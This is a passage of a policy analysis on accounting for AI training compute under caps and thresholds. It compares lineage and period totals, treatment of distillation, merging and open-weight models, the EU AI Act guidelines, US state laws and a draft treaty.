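Another set of rules proposed in 2023 would remove the step by raising the limits slightly every calendar day. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the daily rise would be about 0.13%. For a ceiling of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, about a fifth of the daily training compute of a cluster running at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. The developer would gain no special advantage by holding a run open past 31 December. An international board of experts could also vote to lower the limits quickly after a discovery that made training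 more efficient.

Those rules count much more than the 2023 footprint does. They cover a computation's whole causal history, including any base model, any model that generated some of the training data, and those models' ancestors. A developer can stop tracing once every input is either random or provably older than September 2021. Above one threshold, inspectors would oversee the training as it happened. Above a higher one, training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of the board and all the parties to the rules agreed. The unit is a "standard FLOP", in which a 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, so the type of arithmetic changes the count by less than a factor of two.

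Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, written by Anthony Aguirre in 2025, has a similar definition with a different stopping point. Its "compute causal graph" contains every computation whose result could have changed the model, and an auditor should assume dependence unless there is a clear reason not to. Tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. Fine-tuning adds to the base model's total, as does preparing the fine-tuning data.

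The two 2023 proposals therefore define "ancestor" differently. The footprint counts models whose parameters carried over, while the causal history counts any model whose output had an influence. This difference matters a great deal once developers train models on other models' text.

### Why lineage totals can't fill an allowance

A regulator cannot calculate a developer's period total by adding up lineage totals, because the compute used to train a shared base model is included in the total for every variant. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10²⁷ FLOP and then makes five variants of it, for coding, medicine and so on, with 10²⁶ FLOP each. Its period total is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Each variant has a lineage total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the five add up to 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which counts the base five times.

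Public data can lead to the same error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, its database includes the pretrained base in a model's training compute and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Adding up the totals for one company's models would therefore count any shared base more than once. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a base once when a company released both the base and a fine-tuned version.

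Double counting can also happen within a single workload. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a chip that does 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip's meter adds the 3,000 to its own 2,000, it shows 5,000. The remedy is a log that lists each source separately and keeps only the highest count for each. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes the resulting log as a verifiable "receipt" that travels with the parameters.

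Lineage accounts need the same care when a developer combines models. Suppose the developer combines the five variants into one:

| Counting rule | Total for the combined model |
|---|---|
| Add the components' footprints (*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*) | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Count the shared base once, then add each variant's own compute (Erben and colleagues, for merged models) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Take the largest component (Erben and colleagues, for a new model started from several existing ones) | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

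Only the middle rule counts each operation that went into the model once. When a developer combines existing models, for example by using ten as the starting parts of a bigger one, Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest component. They argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that this is likely to become common. That is a reasonable assumption for a reporting threshold. Under a cap, developers would have much more to gain from hiding compute, so counting each operation once is safer.

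### Whether both accounts are worth keeping

Keeping two accounts means more records, so it is worth asking whether one could do both jobs.

A regulator could try to limit model size by setting a smaller allowance. At 58% growth, an allowance of 0.37 × 10²⁷ FLOP would keep even a continuously trained model below 1.0 × 10²⁷ that year. But it would cut all the developer's other training by 63%. It would also fail if three companies trained the same model in turn, each staying within its own allowance and passing the checkpoint to the next.

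A lineage ceiling alone doesn't limit how many models a developer can train or how many experiments it can run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued algorithmic innovations and calculated how many took less compute than various caps. Even a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A ceiling high enough for a modern model would barely restrict this work. The paper defines a FLOP cap as a limit on the total operations an actor can use in a period, which does limit how many such experiments a developer can run.

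If both limits are set at the same yearly figure, developers can still continue training existing models. A developer whose model is at last year's ceiling can train it up to the new ceiling. At 58% growth, this takes 37% of the new allowance and leaves 63% for different models or experiments. Reaching the same ceiling from random parameters would take the entire allowance, so the two limits don't push developers into wasteful retraining. Most of the data for the second account is already in the first. The regulator only needs to add the checkpoint each run started from.

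What remains are disputes about the contents of each account. Most of them concern the lineage total.

### Compute from before the regime

Compute used before the law took effect falls outside every compliance period, so the period total excludes it. A lineage total has to either include or exclude it. If it is included, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP before the law took effect already exceeds the first ceiling of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

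If the old compute counts in full, the model is over the ceiling from the first day and its owner may not train it further, even to fix a fault. Newcomers may not match the model for about 2.4 years, the time the ceiling takes to triple at 58% growth. If the old compute counts as zero, the owner may add 1.0 × 10²⁷ and reach 4 × 10²⁷, while a newcomer may use only 1.0 × 10²⁷. Counting it as zero also gives every developer a reason to train as much as possible before the law starts.

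*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* counts it in full and deliberately sets its starting point in the past, because a ceiling based on model sizes on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed the talks. One commenter replied that companies without their own GPT-4 would never agree to be second-class until 2029. The proposal's author pointed to nuclear non-proliferation, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The commenter answered that OpenAI, unlike those powers, could not enforce a monopoly by force.

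A separate limit on new training would avoid both extremes. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, one of which sets a strict limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training alone and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training as a whole. Such a limit allows small repairs to an old model but prevents large extensions. Applying it doesn't require knowing how much compute the old model took, but it can't remove the head start of whoever trained that model.

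### Open weights from another developer

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them and continue the training. The downloader's period total includes only the operations the downloader performs. If the original developer was under the same regime, its operations already count toward its own total, and adding them to the downloader's would count them twice.

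The lineage total has to include the original training, or companies could get around the ceiling by publishing a checkpoint and letting an ally continue training it. But whoever downloads the checkpoint may not know how much compute was used to train it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares its training compute with that of other models and lists the gaps in the public data. It could count only a single training stage for one model, left out pretraining for another and counted only one trillion tokens of mid-course training, and assumed that a third used the number of tokens reported for its previous generation. The figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning. Under a ceiling, a regulator would need an official figure for each widely used base model, or a cautious default where the original developer won't supply one.

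The other difficulty is the number of modified models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Almost none would come near a ceiling. A regulator could require lineage records only from developers whose own additional training exceeds a set amount. The EU has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on duties.

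### Distillation from an earlier teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may start with random parameters and so inherit no weights, but it benefits from the compute that went into the teacher. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind distinguishes the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and generate the teacher's outputs. It notes that current policies typically count only the student's training.

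Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 10²⁷ FLOP in year one. In year two, it uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate outputs from the teacher and 10²⁶ FLOP to train a student model on them.

| Account | Compute counted for the student |
|---|---|
| Ancestry by weights only | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Year-two period total, if producing training data counts | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Erben and colleagues, for a teacher that is no longer changing | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
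| Student's compute adjusted for savings of up to tenfold (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Up to 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Full causal history | 1.12 × 10²⁷ |

The period total is again straightforward, because the teacher's training was counted in year one. The answers for the lineage total differ by a factor of 11.

The case for counting the teacher's compute is that distillation works very well. The Epoch AI article cites DistilBERT, a student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train an "incognito" teacher above a threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a marketable student below the threshold. They suggest that the student should face the same duties as its teacher. Some related methods allow the student to overtake the teacher. In one experiment they cite, a game-playing agent that learned from several specialist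 teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42% higher. With such methods, a developer could repeat the three-run manoeuvre without copying any parameters between runs, since each 0.9 × 10²⁷ run would start from random parameters and learn from the model before it.

Full counting can put a student model over the ceiling when its teacher is not, even if the student is the weaker model. With a ceiling of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the teacher is lawful but the student, at 1.12 × 10²⁷, is not. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, and leading developers increasingly do the same to offer models that are cheaper to run. Full counting would close the gap, but it would also effectively ban distilling from any model near the ceiling, which is a serious drawback.

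It would also require facts that developers don't have. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, whose training compute MiniMax presumably didn't know. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from distillation or from AI-written text on the web. A strict causal-history rule with a 2021 cut-off would count that web text too, so almost any model trained on recent web pages would inherit the compute of several large models. Aguirre would stop counting where a human has significantly changed the input, which would remove some of this compute but would be hard to apply to billions of pages.

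A regulator also cannot easily find undeclared teacher models by examining the student model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests a method for detecting whether one model's weights descend from another's. On small language models, fine-tuned and compressed descendants scored high, but distilled students scored about 0.002, close to the scores of unrelated models. A rule that counts teachers would therefore depend on declarations and training data records.

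Other generated data raises the same question. Producing synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget, according to the Epoch AI article. Companies object to tracking such compute because much of what they generate never reaches the final dataset. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate data that any model could reuse, although the EU's AI Act does. They would count it for data that depends on the current state of the model in training.

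One example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only 10¹¹ FLOP. Leaving out the games would therefore omit more than 99% of the compute.

### Discarded work and repeated work

In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving abandoned branches out of a model's training compute, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and Aguirre would exclude trials that people reject on their own judgement. Critics say such exclusions would let developers strategically omit substantial parts of the development process.

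If final runs take the estimated 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending, counting only those runs could miss most of the computation. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

Keeping both a lineage total and a period total can give both sides most of what they want. Compute used on discarded branches counts toward the period total but not the lineage total, since those branches' parameters aren't in the model. If the developer later revives a branch, that branch's compute is added to the new model's lineage total. A developer therefore gains no allowance by labelling a run as abandoned.

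There is a similar but smaller dispute over repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude this recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capabilities. Recalculating all the intermediate results adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of one third. The same run could therefore count as 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the parameter formula and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by hardware measurements, and only the second figure would exceed a limit of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either method would work if the regulator used the same one to set the limit.

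### Small updates and unequal FLOP

Several proposals exempt small updates because counting every one would be tedious. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward a threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or cumulatively. They derive the figure from a published scaling law, in which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise. Erben and colleagues would exempt from detailed tracking any techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute.

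Such margins are generous for a cap. A developer that reported 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP and left out just under 20% of its total could have used almost 1.25 × 10²⁷. The 15% exemption also has to be measured against the original model every time. If each updated model became the new baseline, five updates of 15% would double the lineage total without any of them counting.

The Epoch AI article raises the deeper objection that some FLOP improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, the model the writers believe it was built on. Yet o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it reasoned for longer when answering. Both the 15% and the 20% exemption could have missed that improvement. The article adds that distillation, reward models (which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning)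 and tools such as web search all weaken the link between the usual compute figure and what a model can do.

The published defences of compute mostly concern thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that shares its title with the EU study, argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for picking out models that need scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The Epoch AI article accepts much of this and says its own criticisms don't necessarily make compute policies moot. Erben and colleagues respond to changing methods by recommending reviews twice a year and counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, unless a clear exception applies.

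The objection is stronger against a lineage ceiling than against an allowance. A ceiling is useful only if a model's compute helps predict its abilities, but a developer at the ceiling would move compute from pretraining to whichever stage gave the largest gain. An allowance limits a company's total activity even if the company divides its compute differently among stages. The Epoch AI article suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments over exact definitions of compute.

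### Joint projects

Rules that apply to organisations must define what counts as one organisation. Suppose three companies, each with an allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, jointly train a model with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a third of the compute counts against each company's allowance, all three comply. If the law treats formal partners as a single developer, as one published set of accounting principles does, the outcome depends on whether the partnership gets one allowance or three. With one, the companies would use 2.7 times their allowance, which would give them a reason to cooperate informally instead. But if each partner kept its own allowance, a single company could set up subsidiaries to collect more.

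A lineage ceiling gives the same result under any contract, because the model has had 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training no matter who paid for it. The Frontier Model Forum takes a compatible view of models that several teams train separately and then combine. If the developers train the combination further, it is one model and all the compute counts toward it. If the models only work side by side, as a chatbot and a separate safety filter do, their compute is counted separately.

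To calculate totals for a period, the law has to assign each operation to one account. If operations counted against the allowance of whoever owns the chips, a developer could avoid its own cap by renting computers from a firm with unused allowance. Counting them against the allowance of whoever directs the training, and giving companies under common control a single allowance, would prevent this. Independent partners could divide a run's compute in any proportion, as long as their shares added up to the metered total.

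## What current laws and a draft treaty say

The AI laws now in force use compute as a threshold, not a cap, and none of them assigns compute to a calendar period. Their drafters still had to decide when further training counts as training the same model, which compute to add together, and on what date a duty begins. Anyone drafting a cap would have to answer the same questions, and the EU has published the most detailed answers.

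The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*). The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Most of the detail on counting comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

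### One lifecycle for each model

Distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so the European Commission defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, even if smaller experimental runs came earlier. Anything the provider later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release.

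Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, releases it, and continues training it with another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027. The company then has one model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. It can't present the second run as a separate model below the threshold. A pause of any length between the runs makes no difference, and presumably neither does a new product name.

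Work that others do on the provider's behalf is part of the same lifecycle, so a run split among contractors still falls within one lifecycle. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually their coordinator, though it may be the consortium.

The lifecycle rule is harder to apply when training branches. If a company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then makes five variants from it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, every variant has had 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is below the threshold. But if all five count as one model, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This supports the lower figure, because training a medical variant, for example, does not contribute to a coding variant's capabilities. The broad definition of a lifecycle supports the higher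 figure.

Distilled models raise a similar problem. According to a summary by the legal observatory BioDiritto, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), the guidelines generally place a distilled model in its teacher's lifecycle if the same provider made both. A small student of a systemic-risk teacher would then have the teacher's duties. But the counting rules let the provider leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, which makes more sense if the student is a separate model.

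### An estimate before training, and notice within two weeks

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins, because a company has to reserve chips for such a run well in advance and so should know roughly how much compute it will use. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks.

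A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle. The two weeks then start when the total passes the threshold, or when the provider learns that it will. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, keeps the two-week limit.

For example, a company might plan a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from October to January. On 10 December, it decides to continue at the same speed until the end of March, which will bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice is due by 24 December, although the model won't pass the threshold until about the end of February.

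The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The Commission may fine a provider that fails to notify it, and that provider's duties run from the moment the model met the condition.

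A periodic cap with advance approval could use much of this procedure, but it would also have to split the compute by date, because the EU's total isn't divided into periods. The records would probably allow this split, because the guidelines suggest calculating the compute for each stretch of time separately when the number of chips changes during a run.

### What the provider adds together

The EU's total is close to a lineage total, since it includes the training behind any weights that the provider starts from. The European Commission sorts other compute as follows:

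| Compute used for | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other direct updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including rejected samples |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a distillation teacher | No |
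| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Failed experiments and research that only taught people something | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Companies must count the compute for some of the work they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. It need not count the compute for a failed data-generation experiment if it discards the results. The reasoning for the 100 samples suggests that all of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count, including the bad ones, although the annex on counting doesn't mention them by name.

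In the earlier example, the teacher was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, generating its outputs took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training the student took another 10²⁶. Under the EU's rules, the student's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would fall to 1.0 × 10²⁶ if the company published the generated text. The Commission exempts published synthetic data because nobody may be able to distinguish it from other public data. This reason is sensible when a company trains on web pages written with the help of someone else's chatbot, but less convincing when the company publishes its own data and knows how much compute it took to generate. The drafter of a cap could limit the exemption to data that the developer did not generate.

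The guidelines don't specify whether a company that merges several variants should count their shared base once or several times, though counting it once fits their general rule better. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

### Estimates that may be wrong by 30%

A provider may estimate compute by any method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make some estimates before training ends. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

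A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it may have exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Such an underestimate does limited harm, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold.

The same margin would badly weaken a cap. A developer that used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP could report exactly its allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷. If allowances grew by 58% a year, the extra 30% would equal almost seven months of growth. A regulator could accept such a margin in an estimate made before a run, but the final figure would have to come from measurement.

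### When another company becomes the provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a model that another company has modified. Under a separate test in the guidelines, the other company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

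The one-third threshold is high. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so another company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to pass the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional cases. Those that do only have to document their own changes and new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

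The European Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones.

If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead:

- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model poses systemic risk;
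- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models.

These defaults are usually stricter than the normal test. For the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model above, the normal limit is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 90 times the default. A company that modifies an open model therefore has good reason to find out how the original developer trained it. Under a lineage ceiling, a cautious default would instead assume a high figure for the unknown compute, because that compute would count against the new model.

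The one-third test doesn't apply to the original provider, so it can double a model's training compute and still have the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with the spring consultation version and finds that the Commission made the original provider's exclusion explicit only in the final text.

It can also be unclear who is modifying a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Some of the fine-tuning customers order could therefore count as the original provider's own development.

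### Whether successive modifications add up

The guidelines do not require anyone to add together successive modifications by other companies. The test compares "the modification" with "the original model", and neither term has a definition that covers a series of modifications.

Suppose a model is first trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and three unrelated companies train it further in turn. Each adds 30% to the total compute used on the model so far.

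| Stage | Compute added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| First company | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Second company | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | 8.45 × 10²⁴ |
| Third company | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The guidelines don't specify which version counts as "the original model". If it is the version each company received, none of the three companies has passed the one-third mark, even though the final model is above the systemic-risk threshold. If it is always the first model in the chain, the second and third companies become providers, because they added amounts equal to 39% and 51% of that model's compute.

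A single modification can have the same result. If a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. This passes the threshold because the compute used to train the inherited weights counts, but the added compute is only 31% of the original, too little to meet the usual test for becoming a new provider.

The Commission has discretion in such cases, because one third is only an indicative criterion and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. If one company split a 60% modification into two halves a month apart, the Commission could reasonably treat them as a single modification. It would be harder to combine modifications by three independent companies, because the first may not know what the others will do, and the last may have made only a modest change. The Commission could also designate the final model as posing systemic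 risk, but it would still have to decide who the provider was.

A later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also covers modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. This could help when companies work together, but it isn't a rule for adding up their compute.

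### The 15% test

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a 15% exemption. That figure is lower than the one in the EU's test, and it applies to the total of successive changes.

The two tests have different purposes. The one-third test decides whether a second company takes on duties, whereas the 15% test decides whether further training enters a model's compute total at all. They can still give opposite answers to the practical question of whether the law takes notice of a change:

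| Further training by another company | One-third test | 15% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original compute | Ignored | Ignored |
| 20% | Ignored | Counted |
| Two rounds of 10% | Ignored | Counted |
| Two rounds of 20% | Unclear | Counted |
| 40% | Company becomes a provider | Counted |

The basis for the 15% figure is better documented. It is a scaling law, fitted to experiments, in which about 15% more compute reduces prediction error by 2%, just enough to measure. By the same formula, a third more compute reduces error by about 4%, so the EU's test would ignore some changes that a developer could measure.

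The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but it doesn't derive the figure from experiments. It acknowledges that few modifications were that large in 2025. It describes the test as forward-looking and may change it.

But a scaling law for prediction error is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because it describes the effect of training a model longer on general text, not of using reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Both tests would probably have missed OpenAI's o1 if another company had trained it from GPT-4o.

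If a lineage ceiling rose by 58% a year, leaving out 15% would put a model between three and four months ahead of schedule, and leaving out a third would put it seven or eight months ahead. Either is tolerable if a model can benefit from the exemption only once.

### Models already on the market and models in training

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, when companies had many models in use and others still in training. The transitional rules depend on when a provider first placed a model on the EU market, not on when training started or finished. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Providers of later models had to comply at once, though the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

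| Hypothetical model | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Released in the EU in June 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Finished in May 2025, released in September 2025 | From 2025 |
| Still in training on 2 August 2025, released in 2026 | From 2025 |
| Released in June 2025, trained further by the same provider in 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Released in June 2025, changed significantly by another company in 2026 | From 2026, for the modified model |

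A model in training on 2 August 2025 gets no exemption for the compute already used. The European Commission asked providers who expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. This included providers who had finished a model or were only planning one for later release. The Commission expected providers to notify it by 16 August 2025 if such a model was going to pose systemic risk. It also promised particular consideration to companies that had never placed a systemic-risk model on the market.

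The transitional period covers an older model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle", which includes all later development by the same provider. A company could release a model in June 2025, double the model's training compute in 2026 and apparently still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that trained an equally capable model from scratch in 2026 would have to comply immediately. For two years the rule favours established companies that continue training old models. A cap that exempted "existing models" on the same terms would give them a much larger advantage, because it would exempt compute itself and might never expire.

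Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that if another company significantly changes an old model, the rules should apply to the modified version from 2 August 2025. The law firm adds that this may not be straightforward, because the guidelines seem to avoid calling the modified version a new model.

Providers don't have to retrain an older model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible for past actions or would be a disproportionate burden. They must, however, disclose and justify such gaps.

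Market placement is a reasonable date to use in a law about products, but under a compute cap it would have the same weakness as any other release date. The definition does cover some unreleased models, because using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others can count as placing it on the market.

### Whether the Commission revised its rules in 2026

A 2026 regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act but left the compute rules described here unchanged. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, still shows the rules for general-purpose models applying from August 2025 and enforcement starting in August 2026. A page on *Article 111* still lists the 2027 deadline for older models alongside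 the amended dates for high-risk systems.

Sources give different dates for the guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from 30 July 2026, dates a publication on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 and later mentions guidelines issued on 28 April 2026. It describes no new content, and its thresholds and deadlines are those of the 2025 text. The European Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025, so Mayer Brown's July date is probably off by one year. BioDiritto gives November 2025 for what appear to be the same rules. As of 5 December 2026, no revised version is known.

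The systemic-risk threshold is also still 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged a change and that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Keeping the threshold fixed gradually creates paperwork for more models, whereas keeping a compute cap fixed would gradually stop more training. The drafters of a cap would therefore need to set a timetable for updating it.

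### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year and adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning the next therefore has a frontier model.

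The statute is less clear about training by several companies. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If three unrelated companies train the same model in turn with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, the model receives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but apparently none of the companies is a frontier developer. The EU would treat the second company as a provider because it used as much compute as the original developer.

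California's duties depend on several dates. The definition covers companies that only intend to use that much compute, so it can apply as soon as training begins. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The strictest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This annual test measures revenue, not compute, and companies can look up their revenue in their accounts.

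New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought its definitions largely into line with California's, including the treatment of later fine-tuning. The bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. This approach can cover distilled models whose own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without requiring anyone to count the compute used to train the original model.

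### Quarterly reports under a revoked order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closer to periodic accounting. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including any that a company planned to start within six months. A nine-month run would have appeared in several reports, but the repetition would have been harmless because nobody planned to add the reports together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

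### A draft treaty with limits on each run

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. This draft treaty has no legal force. Its article on training would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them, so that the agreement's technical body could review and monitor them. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

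The draft defines post-training as a training run after a model's pretraining. Any further training of an AI created before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training. The owner of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before then could therefore add up to 10²³ FLOP in one run, a thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

A model still in training when the agreement took effect would be harder to classify. If a half-trained checkpoint counts as an existing AI, its developer may add only 10²³ FLOP in one run; otherwise, the 10²⁴ limit applies to the entire run. This hardly matters for a run planned at 10²⁶ FLOP, which the developer would have to stop either way. A growth limit that let large runs continue would need a more precise rule for unfinished models.

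The training article sets its limits for each run and has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Read literally, it would let an owner train an old model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, finish, and do the same again. The owner would have to report each of those runs in advance, which gives the technical body a chance to notice the pattern. But the owner could instead use runs of just under 10²² FLOP, which need no report. Eleven of them could total more than the 10²³ FLOP allowed in a single post-training run.

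The low limit on post-training makes it slow to build a large model this way. A developer that pretrained a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and wanted to triple that total could not do two more runs of the same size. If the additional training counts as post-training, the developer would need 18 runs of 10²³ FLOP each, all reported beforehand. If the developer called it a continuation of pretraining, the technical body could treat it as part of the original run, which would then exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

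## How shipping, aviation, tax and arms-control rules handle the same problems

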